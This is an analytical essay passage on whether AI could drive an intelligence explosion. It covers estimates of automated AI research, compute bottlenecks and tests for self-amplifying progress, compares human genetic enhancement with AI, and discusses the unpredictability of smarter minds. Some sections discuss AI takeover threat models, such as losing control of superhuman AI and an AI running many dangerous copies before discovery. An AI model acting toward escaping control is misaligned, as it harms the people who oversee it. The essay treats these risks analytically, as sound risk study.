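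One estimate of how many AI researchers a company could run starts with OpenAI's computers, which can produce about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing than today's models, and that the company uses none of its computing to serve customers.

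Such a workforce would make progress accelerate only if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which covered three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for two of the three subfields are also compatible with progress slowing down.

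Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This count leaves out company researchers who don't publish and people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed. Existing estimates of *r* for AI measure progress by the reduction in computing needed to train a system to a given level. But the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the computing needed to *run* a system, and nobody knows whether *r* is similar for reductions in that computing.

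To work out how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. They take 4.5 months for the first, so nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be a little more than ten times as fast, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The 17 months begin at full automation, which has not happened. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else becomes a bottleneck.

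A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprisingly high, because economists usually expect duplicated work to keep λ below 1. The estimate may be high because computing grew along with the number of researchers, so λ includes the effects of both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* look too high.

The starting speed is also uncertain. Doubling every 4.5 months gives more than a sixfold gain per year, but Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold. In the table, *r* stays at Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39, and only λ (with β to match) and the starting speed vary.

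| Assumptions after full automation | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' figures | 17 |
| Software starts by improving threefold a year | 29 |
| λ is 0.75 | 30 |
| Both changes | 51 |

Even 51 months would be extraordinarily fast, but λ also determines how much the software has to improve. With Chan and colleagues' figures, a tenfold speed-up requires software to become about 360 times as good. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger gain than that between 2019 and 2026, when the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold. With λ at 0.75, the same speed-up requires software to become about 60,000 times as good, and it might reach its limits first.

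Training time is another problem for the 17-month calculation. The third doubling would take about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Companies can improve a model after its main training or include several doublings' worth of better methods in a single new model, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

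Some omissions make the estimate too low instead. Most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made after the main training. Greater ability may also be worth more than greater numbers, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

### Whether computing is the bottleneck

The 17-month calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, as does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of how AI takes over research tasks. If computing power is a bottleneck, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

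*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu (2025), is the inconclusive attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, Whitfill and Wu compared research computing per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. If computing can easily replace people, companies should use much more of it per employee when it becomes cheap relative to wages.

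Two analyses of the same data gave opposite answers on whether more researchers could make up for limited computing. The first measured computing in raw operations and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1, which means they could. The second allowed for the size of the largest models by counting the full-size experiments a company could run, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

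The answers differ because computing became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if it was replacing people. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting relatively more expensive, they probably can't easily do without it.

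Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they priced computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

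The choice between the two depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can predict how a full-size model will behave from a model a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But if that ratio stays fixed, the gain comes only once. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they improve the experiments and the full-size models in the same proportion. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, or find improvements that need no experiments.

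Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present feedback loop, in which people still do much of the work, is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, which in turn helps it find better algorithms. They then add human labour, computing and data as possible bottlenecks, and finally the revenue that pays for more of each.

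To compare the model with data, they multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI gained from better algorithms

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. From these values, they calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

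The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff have become four times as productive since then, the gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Labour is only one input to research, so total research effort must have risen by less than the staff's productivity.

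This calculation is rough, and different inputs can reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the fourfold gain would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite data that make the loop look weaker. The data imply that one point on the index is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. For that to raise total research effort by 15%, running AI researchers would have to account for at least half of all research spending. They think this share is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments, though no company publishes it. But it is rising quickly. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by AI agents writing code internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July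 2026.

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say the most uncertain part of the model is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite the same calculation and agree that the loop is below the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### How to recognise a self-amplifying loop

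Companies have been buying far more computing, so rapid progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own improvement. Since 2010, the amount of computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Stronger evidence would be algorithms improving faster with each generation of AI while computing, data and human staff stay the same. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which each system in a series must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

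A company could run a version of this test by giving several generations of its models the same training program to improve, with the same amount of computing power and no human help. That amount would have to include the computing power used to run the AI researchers themselves, because otherwise a hundredfold increase in their number could look like an improvement in their ability. If each generation found larger percentage gains than the last, even when starting from the program its predecessor had already improved, more computing power could not be the reason.

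Outsiders can only try to subtract the effect of growing inputs, which requires data that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also cite evidence that algorithmic efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so it would help to measure progress at a fixed training size as well.

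A short acceleration could also be misleading, because progress might speed up only until it is limited by a part of the training process that AI can't improve.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates whether the effect of each improvement grows or shrinks from one development cycle to the next, much as epidemiologists calculate whether each infection leads to more than one other. In this model, AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerate. If companies learn from one another's improvements, this can also happen across the industry before it happens within any single company, so a test inside one company could miss it.

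## How human enhancement compares with AI in speed and danger

An AI company can train, test and release a new model within months, so it can run the loop in step 5 several times while a child learns to read. Some writers expect a similar loop in people. *Biointelligence Explosion* predicts an "exponential growth of genomic rewrites" once humans can rewrite their own genes. An obvious objection is that people take a long time to grow up, so each round of the loop would take much longer than it does in AI.

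### How long one cycle takes

Before anyone can use a new method of enhancement, researchers have to develop it, test it on people and persuade regulators to approve it. Nobody knows how long it will take to develop a way of making human eggs from stem cells. A new drug often takes about ten years to go from the first human tests to approval, and regulators would probably be more cautious about a genetic change that children pass on to their own children. A trial that measured adult intelligence would take another twenty years or so, because the participants would start as embryos, though companies already sell embryo selection without waiting for such a trial.

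In the last stage, an enhanced child grows up and becomes a researcher, which takes 20 to 30 years. Researchers can work on the next method during that time, so the earlier stages don't have to lengthen every cycle, but each new generation still has to go through childhood and training.

Suppose that embryo selection adds 5 IQ points per generation, about the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos with a fairly good score, and that each generation takes 28 years. A gain of 30 points then takes

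30 ÷ 5 = 6 generations, and 6 × 28 = 168 years

By then, the average enhanced person would have an IQ of 130 on today's scale, which about one person in 44 already exceeds. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people have children only with each other, since otherwise each generation would lose some of the gain.

A feedback loop would make the gains grow, because cleverer geneticists would find better methods. If each generation's gain were a fifth larger than the last, a 30-point gain would take five generations, or 140 years. If the gains doubled each generation, it would take three, or 84 years. Cleverer researchers can increase the gain per generation, but they can't do much to shorten the time children take to grow up.

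If AI companies released a new model every six months, they would go through 56 generations in the same 28 years. Each generation of AI might bring a smaller improvement than a generation of people, but 56 improvements of 2% each would compound to a threefold gain.

### Methods that would shorten the wait

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (his term for cognitive enhancement), compares the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He labels his table of estimates "made-up numbers". The table below shows how long each cycle might take if the method worked.

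| Method | Wait in each cycle | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a couple's embryos | About 28 years | Yes, with small gains |
| Iterated embryo selection | About 5 years in the laboratory, then 28 | No |
| Editing genes in adult brains | Perhaps a few years | No |
| Whole brain emulation | Hours to months | No |
| Training new AI models | Months | Yes |

Iterated embryo selection fits many generations of selection into one human generation, though the resulting children still take as long to grow up. Benson-Tilsen prefers a related method in which cells in a dish would repeatedly reshuffle their DNA, as they do when the body makes eggs and sperm, while technicians kept the best ones. He calculates that this could raise a genetic score for IQ by ten standard deviations in a few months. If the score explains about 12% of the variation in IQ, he expects a gain of at least 50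 points.

That would be more than six rounds of ordinary embryo selection achieve in 168 years. But the calculation assumes that the score works as well on extreme genomes as on ordinary ones, which nobody has tested. If the score explains only 4.9% of the variation, as critics of the embryo-screening companies estimate, the same selection would add about 33 points. A cell also needs the right epigenomic state (the chemical marks that control which genes are active) to develop into a healthy baby. Producing that state is an unsolved problem, and Benson-Tilsen calls it the main bottleneck.

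Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen thinks that editing genes in the adult brain might add at most 30 to 45 IQ points (two or three standard deviations). But many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood, and no one can yet deliver the edits to enough brain cells without damaging DNA. He also considers using electrodes to add connections within one brain or between two. Current implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect would take over a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

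Emulation would have the shortest cycle, but nobody has yet completely emulated even a worm. So only one enhancement method in the table exists, and it offers small gains after a long wait.

### A few exceptional people

The 168-year calculation is about averages, but scientific progress may depend more on a small number of exceptional people. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, only about one person in a trillion would score that high, so probably nobody alive does. He thinks building safe AI will require solving philosophical problems that the present population couldn't solve in the few decades available.

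If his method worked and produced children with an average IQ of 150 and the usual spread, about one in 8,000 of them would reach 205. A million births would then produce around 120 such people in one generation. An IQ of 205 has no agreed meaning, but if these people could learn things that nobody can learn now, they would satisfy step 3 of the argument without any loop.

They wouldn't satisfy step 5, though, unless they also shortened the cycle, because their children would still take 28 years to become researchers. They might well decide that building AI was the fastest way to create better minds.

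Many people expect AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's or better, long before any of this could happen. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* defends genetic enhancement but concedes that it would be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrived within 15 years. Its main reply is that nobody should be so confident about the date. *New cause area*, a 2026 post, argues that finding a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce the risk of human extinction by about a percentage point. This figure is a guess, and the benefit depends on something else keeping people safe for the first 40 years.

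### Enhancing people first

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people should stop trying to build superintelligence. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* suggests using the time to make some humans smarter so that they can solve the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that reliably has the goals its makers intend.

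Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is solvable but too hard for present researchers, who can't reliably tell when they have solved it. They compare them to alchemists, who were often convinced they knew how to turn lead into gold. A mistaken alchemist could try again, but a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can sometimes get a hard problem right without much trial and error, because Einstein worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

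Some researchers would rather give the alignment problem to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve it would also be clever enough to be dangerous, and people would have no good way to check its answer. They argue that humans are "pre-aligned" because even the smartest have the same basic social motives as everyone else. The enhanced researchers would need only enough ability to design a safe superintelligence, without becoming superintelligent themselves.

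The plan depends heavily on good judgement, which may not increase with IQ, so selecting embryos for IQ might produce brilliant researchers who are just as overconfident as their predecessors. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and want people to explore other options too.

The plan is also slow. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside AI development. The enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment. If the method took ten years to develop and the children took 28 to become researchers, the work would start 38 years after the halt began, and the halt might have to last half a century. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey had researched genetic enhancement for a few years before switching to AI alignment, and thought there wasn't time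 for even one generation.

Vinge doubted that anyone could enforce such a halt. He argued that even if every government feared superhuman AI, its military and economic advantages would be so large that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Enforcement would probably get harder over time. Training a leading model now takes a huge number of chips, which inspectors could look for. But better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing needed to match older models, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller computers unless research on algorithms also stopped.

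*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile article in Truthdig, says that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military action that risked a nuclear war to prevent superintelligence. Even if that description is unfair, a worldwide ban needs some way to deal with a country that refuses to obey it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who oppose human enhancement can still support the ban. It is harder to support enhancement without the ban, because they think enhancement would then come too late.

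### Could cleverer people make AI more dangerous?

Enhancement might even shorten the time available, since many of the smartest people already work on making AI more capable. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this concern is valid, but in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) he answers it with Bostrom's reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent would probably help.

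The first premise is the weak point. A much less intelligent population could not build advanced AI, so it would face no risk from it. More intelligence might make people better at building AI before it makes them wise enough to stop.

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good outcomes usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He thinks it is likewise easier to build an AI that causes a disaster than one that helps people, so extra intelligence should help more with building the helpful one. Someone trying to build any powerful AI can also learn from failed attempts, while someone trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt. Even so, the disastrous AI may be built first, and building the helpful one later would then be useless.

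He also expects that cleverer people would cure diseases and make the world richer, which would leave less reason to gamble on AI. Cleverer AI researchers would, he expects, see the danger more easily, though he admits that very clever people can deceive themselves when their jobs depend on it. A company might also prefer AI because it is cheaper than human geniuses and can work all night.

### An enhanced elite

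Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he decided it might not be, because enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he suggested that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from animals with teeth and claws.

This conflicts with the idea that humans are already aligned, although both views start from the fact that enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives. Those motives include affection and fairness, but also ambition and loyalty to one's own group. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people could reasonably fear a power grab. As safeguards, they propose choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in well-designed institutions. But someone who wanted power would have a strong reason to appear altruistic.

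How many people have access to enhancement may matter more than their motives. Benson-Tilsen argues that the majority usually restrains people who behave badly, but could fail to do so if only a minority had a technology that made them much more capable. Widespread enhancement would strengthen the majority. At first, however, price will limit access, as it does now with embryo screening. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* notes that new inventions can take years to spread through rich countries and much longer to reach poor ones. It also warns that groups racing to enhance people first would be tempted to cut corners.

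Even people who could afford enhancement might not stay ahead for long. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, describes an "enhanced rat race" in which each group of enhanced people risks losing out to the next group, whose enhancements are better. Genetic methods reduce this danger because they are slow. With 28 years between generations, someone could have most of a career before more able competitors arrived, and governments would have time to widen access. A treatment for adults that improved every year would give both much less time.

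### Is it easier to harm than to help?

An enhanced elite might misuse its power, but a single malicious person could also do enormous damage. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it is easier to cause great harm than an equally great benefit. Scientific progress puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. In a large population, at least a few people will want to use such weapons. They conclude that people also need moral enhancement, such as biological treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. No existing treatment is nearly effective enough.

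The chance of a deliberate catastrophe rises with the number of people able to cause one. If one in a million of these people would independently choose to do so in any year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% with a thousand such people and about 63% with a million. A moral treatment that halved that one-in-a-million rate would lower the 63% only to 39%.

The philosopher John Harris rejected the argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He cited a passenger who stopped a bomber on a plane carrying 290 people, and vaccines that save millions of lives, to show that helping can be as quick as harming. He argued that delaying scientific progress would also lead to deaths, and that moral enhancement would not protect anyone from asteroids, new diseases or careless mistakes. Harris also thought that much immoral behaviour rests on false beliefs, so better reasoning and education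 should improve morality. He saw cognitive enhancement as people's best defence.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that the passenger could save 290 people only because someone else had put them in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day, but very few ever get the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them can end it. Nuclear war could end all worthwhile life on Earth forever, but nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

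Persson and Savulescu are right about this asymmetry, but it doesn't show that cognitive enhancement would do more harm than good. In 2008 they claimed only that faster scientific progress was worse in one respect. They later speculated that further technological progress has been bad overall since people became able to destroy all life, and will be until people can handle that power responsibly. Even then, they said they didn't want to pause cognitive enhancement, because scientists might need it to find methods of moral enhancement in time. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, make a similar argument against waiting for moral enhancement first. Practical Ethics' *Moral enhancement wont work* (2014) adds that people with today's moral faults would have to design and run any moral enhancement programme.

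How dangerous cognitive enhancement is depends on whether a lack of intelligence is what stops people from building such weapons. If the main obstacles are materials, equipment and the police, a gain of a few IQ points would make little difference. A widely available AI that could guide ordinary people through expert work might increase the number of capable people much faster than enhancement would.

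### Competition between future minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes a danger that requires no malice. He imagines emulated minds that can copy themselves and redesign their own parts. Minds that spend time on play, art or friendship have fewer resources left for making copies, so those that only work could gradually replace them. In another version, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better. The result might be a rich, technologically advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

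Suppose that minds devoted entirely to work leave 1% more copies in each generation than other minds. If the two kinds start out equal in number, the workers will outnumber the others by about 21,000 to one after a thousand generations. That would take 28,000 years for humans with 28-year generations, and less than three years for software that could copy itself every day. This kind of competition is therefore not an urgent threat to people with biological bodies.

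Competition might also preserve some of what people value. Friendship helps people cooperate, and art and humour may have evolved partly because they showed off a person's abilities. But minds with more efficient ways to cooperate or prove their abilities might give up friendship, art and humour. Bostrom concludes that under certain conditions, the only remedy would be worldwide control over which kinds of mind could multiply. This would require an authority powerful enough to stop anyone from gaining an advantage by breaking the rules, and that authority could itself be dangerous.

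### Compared with losing control of AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to *AI Frontiers' summary of their book* (2025). A Lawfare review calls their central claim unproven and says it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI exists. A comparison with human enhancement should therefore treat disaster as possible in both cases, not as certain with AI.

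A genetically enhanced person would probably still be easier to control than an AI. She would spend about twenty years growing up among other people, who could learn what she was like. She would need sleep, she couldn't copy herself, and the police could arrest her if she turned out to be dangerous. People also have long experience of restraining ambitious humans, although they have often failed. An AI could have motives unlike any person's, and its owner could run many copies before anyone discovered that they were dangerous.

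The advantage is smaller for the catastrophes that worry Persson and Savulescu. One enhanced person with a sufficiently destructive weapon could do irreversible harm, and having human motives would not make her less dangerous if they included hatred.

Emulation has the shortest cycle of the human enhancement methods, and its dangers are the most like those of AI. It would lose most of the protection that slowness provides, because an emulated person could think quickly and make copies of herself. Benson-Tilsen warns that an imperfect copy of a brain might have different values from the original, especially since the parts most involved in motivation are harder to model than the cortex. Even a failed attempt might teach researchers how to build powerful AI.

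## Predicting a mind smarter than ours

Step 6 of the argument is that nobody can forecast what follows once better minds exist. Vinge first met this difficulty while writing fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind, and he thought the important sequel would be about the first enhanced human. *Vingean uncertainty*, an online article on reasoning about smarter agents, quotes his account of trying to write something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected his attempt with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

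By 1993 Vinge thought that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon. The difficulty was real, but novelists have to supply a character's actual thoughts and words, and someone who can't do that for a superhuman character may still be able to forecast a good deal about it.

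Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity explains why he expected a limit to prediction and not just a faster version of the present. He illustrated the weak kind with a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so that a year of planning takes about half a minute of their time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape. The jailers would fail to keep up, but they could understand the escape plan if someone showed it to them. A strongly superhuman mind would have insights that people could never reach, however long they had, just as a dog's mind would never reach a human insight, however fast it ran. This comparison assumes that the gap between such a mind and ours would be like the one between people and dogs.

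His argument mixes three claims: that people cannot predict a smarter mind's choices, cannot grasp its ideas, and cannot know its aims. Any of these can be true without the others. A dog cannot understand what a job is, but it can learn when its owner comes home from work. A chess beginner knows that a grandmaster is trying to win and can often follow the reason for a move once someone explains it, but could not have predicted the move. A spy's colleagues may understand everything he says without knowing which side he is on.

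### Predicting its choices

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all its moves could have played as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. So programmers who build a chess program that plays better than they do cannot predict all its moves without a computer's help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this rule to smarter agents in general.

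Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game much better than the moves. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, in which people cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but can predict something about the results.

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than the other's, then

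expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a 400-point advantage, the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points it is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. Now suppose that a spectator can guess the stronger player's next move half the time. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion. As the stronger player improves, the result becomes more certain and the moves probably become harder to guess.

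A forecast of a game's result doesn't have to come from forecasts of the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* shows this by comparing the chess computer Deep Blue with an invented player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator gives every legal move a probability. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the spectator would give in the same position. On any single turn, the spectator therefore gives the same probabilities to both players' moves. But the spectator still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly, and one bad move in a long game can be enough to lose it.

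A surprising move also means different things depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks poor, it has probably calculated that the move is better than the one the spectator preferred, so the spectator should expect it to win sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. The spectator knows how Deep Blue selects moves, and a list of probabilities leaves that out.

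An agent's skill makes the outcome predictable only to someone who knows the agent's goal. Suppose a program has an 800-point rating advantage but is equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose. It will score about 0.99 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, so its expected score is about 0.5, the same as for two equally good players. A spectator can expect a one-sided game but can't tell which side will win.

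Chess makes prediction easier in two further ways. Elo ratings summarise the results of many earlier games, but nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The rules also limit what can happen. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI that acts in the wider world has far more options, including some that an opponent may not know exist. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, any careful person can play perfectly, so even a superintelligence could not surprise them with a better move.

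Like Deep Blue's programmers, a mind that designs a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. Each generation in an intelligence explosion would therefore need general reasons to trust the next. A cautious designer without them might stop, which is one of the motivational obstacles Chalmers described.

### Grasping its ideas

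The fullest debate about whether people could understand superhuman minds took place in 1998. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment, hoping for a more focused discussion than the subject usually got. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

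Bostrom's comment, *Singularity and Predictability*, pointed out that calling the world after the singularity unpredictable is a very strong claim, because it implies that nobody *can* know anything about that world beyond what follows from physics, not just that nobody knows much now. If that were true, people would have no reason to try to make the change go well, since they couldn't foresee the effects of their actions. This doesn't prove the claim false, but someone who believes it can't consistently recommend precautions.

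Hanson attacked the analogy that made the claim attractive, Vinge's comparison of people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. He replied that a creature isn't always baffled by minds a few levels above its own. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything. Humans can, and language lets them describe an enormous range of things they have never met. He thought people already knew enough about minds in general to understand a lot about minds much more capable than their own. New concepts might be necessary, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them. He cited how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

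Groups also understand things that no individual does. Damien Sullivan, another participant, had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies design and repair the planes. A fair test of whether humanity could understand a superhuman idea would let thousands of specialists divide the work.

*Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998), an earlier message to the same list, quotes an objection by Sullivan from the theory of computing. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a universal computer can carry out any procedure that someone could follow step by step. Researchers who try to build a mind as a computer program rely on this idea. Sullivan found it incoherent to then assume that the finished program would do something beyond any universal computer. He could believe in a mind too fast to follow, or one that combined the talents of Einstein, Bach and Darwin, but not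 one that people couldn't understand at all.

The physicist David Deutsch takes a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers" and argues that they can understand anything that any mind can understand. Brains have limited speed and memory, but people can extend both with computers and writing. On this view, strong superhumanity is impossible because other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory.

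In answer to the fictional General Intelligence Theorem, Yudkowsky argues that a person can follow every step of a calculation without understanding its subject. The same objection applies to Deutsch's claim. Deutsch could reply that this person merely lacks a good explanation, since his claim is about explanation and not just calculation. But nobody has shown that every true idea has an explanation short enough to read in a human lifetime. An explanation of ten billion words would take about 350 years to read at 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. A team could share the reading, but then one member would have to understand a summary of what the others had read.

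Even if Deutsch is right, understanding an idea once it has been explained is much easier than predicting it. Physics students now learn quantum mechanics, but no physicist in 1800 could have forecast it. Deutsch argues that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who predicted a discovery in detail would already have made it. That argument would support a limited version of step 6, but it doesn't depend on superhuman minds and has applied throughout human history.

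Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. Consciousness is probably a small part of the human mind. A superhuman mind might be similar, with a conscious part not much deeper than a person's and vast unconscious processing that it experienced as extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind is easier to imagine, but people might still be unable to follow its reasoning. If it understood its intuitions only as well as people understand their hunches, it might be unable to explain them.

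Vinge was content to claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and Hanson agreed that this was hard to object to. But at the end of the debate, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans existed. The complaint was reasonable, since the milder claim is believable mainly because it rules out so little, and nobody could say how much less understandable the future would have to be for Vinge to be right.

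Finney showed that some predictions require little understanding. He took the comparison between humans and insects seriously and asked what insects can predict about people. A butterfly doesn't know what a person is, but it flies away from large moving animals, including people, some of whom try to catch it. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have long lived successfully alongside people, with instincts that reflect the few facts about human behaviour that matter to them.

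However, insects evolved these instincts over countless generations of contact with large animals, so the instincts don't help against new dangers. Cockroaches did not evolve around insecticide, for example, and most insects that meet an unfamiliar poison die. People have the large advantage of being able to reason about dangers they have never met, but the example still offers little comfort about a mind that can invent new methods.

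### What no mind could do

People can also predict some things that a superintelligence will not do, because physics limits every mind. In a survey of mathematical models of the singularity, Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits a one-kilogram system with a radius of one metre to about 10⁴³ bits of information. This rules out infinite intelligence, but it is very loose, at more than 10²⁸ times Zheng and Meister's estimate of what all the synapses in a human brain can store.

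Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow rapidly, set tighter limits on what any mind can predict. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces the error is 5¹², or about 244 million, times as large, so an error that started at the size of an atom is now as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond that point. Greater intelligence would not help, because the prediction fails for lack of information about the ball's starting position.

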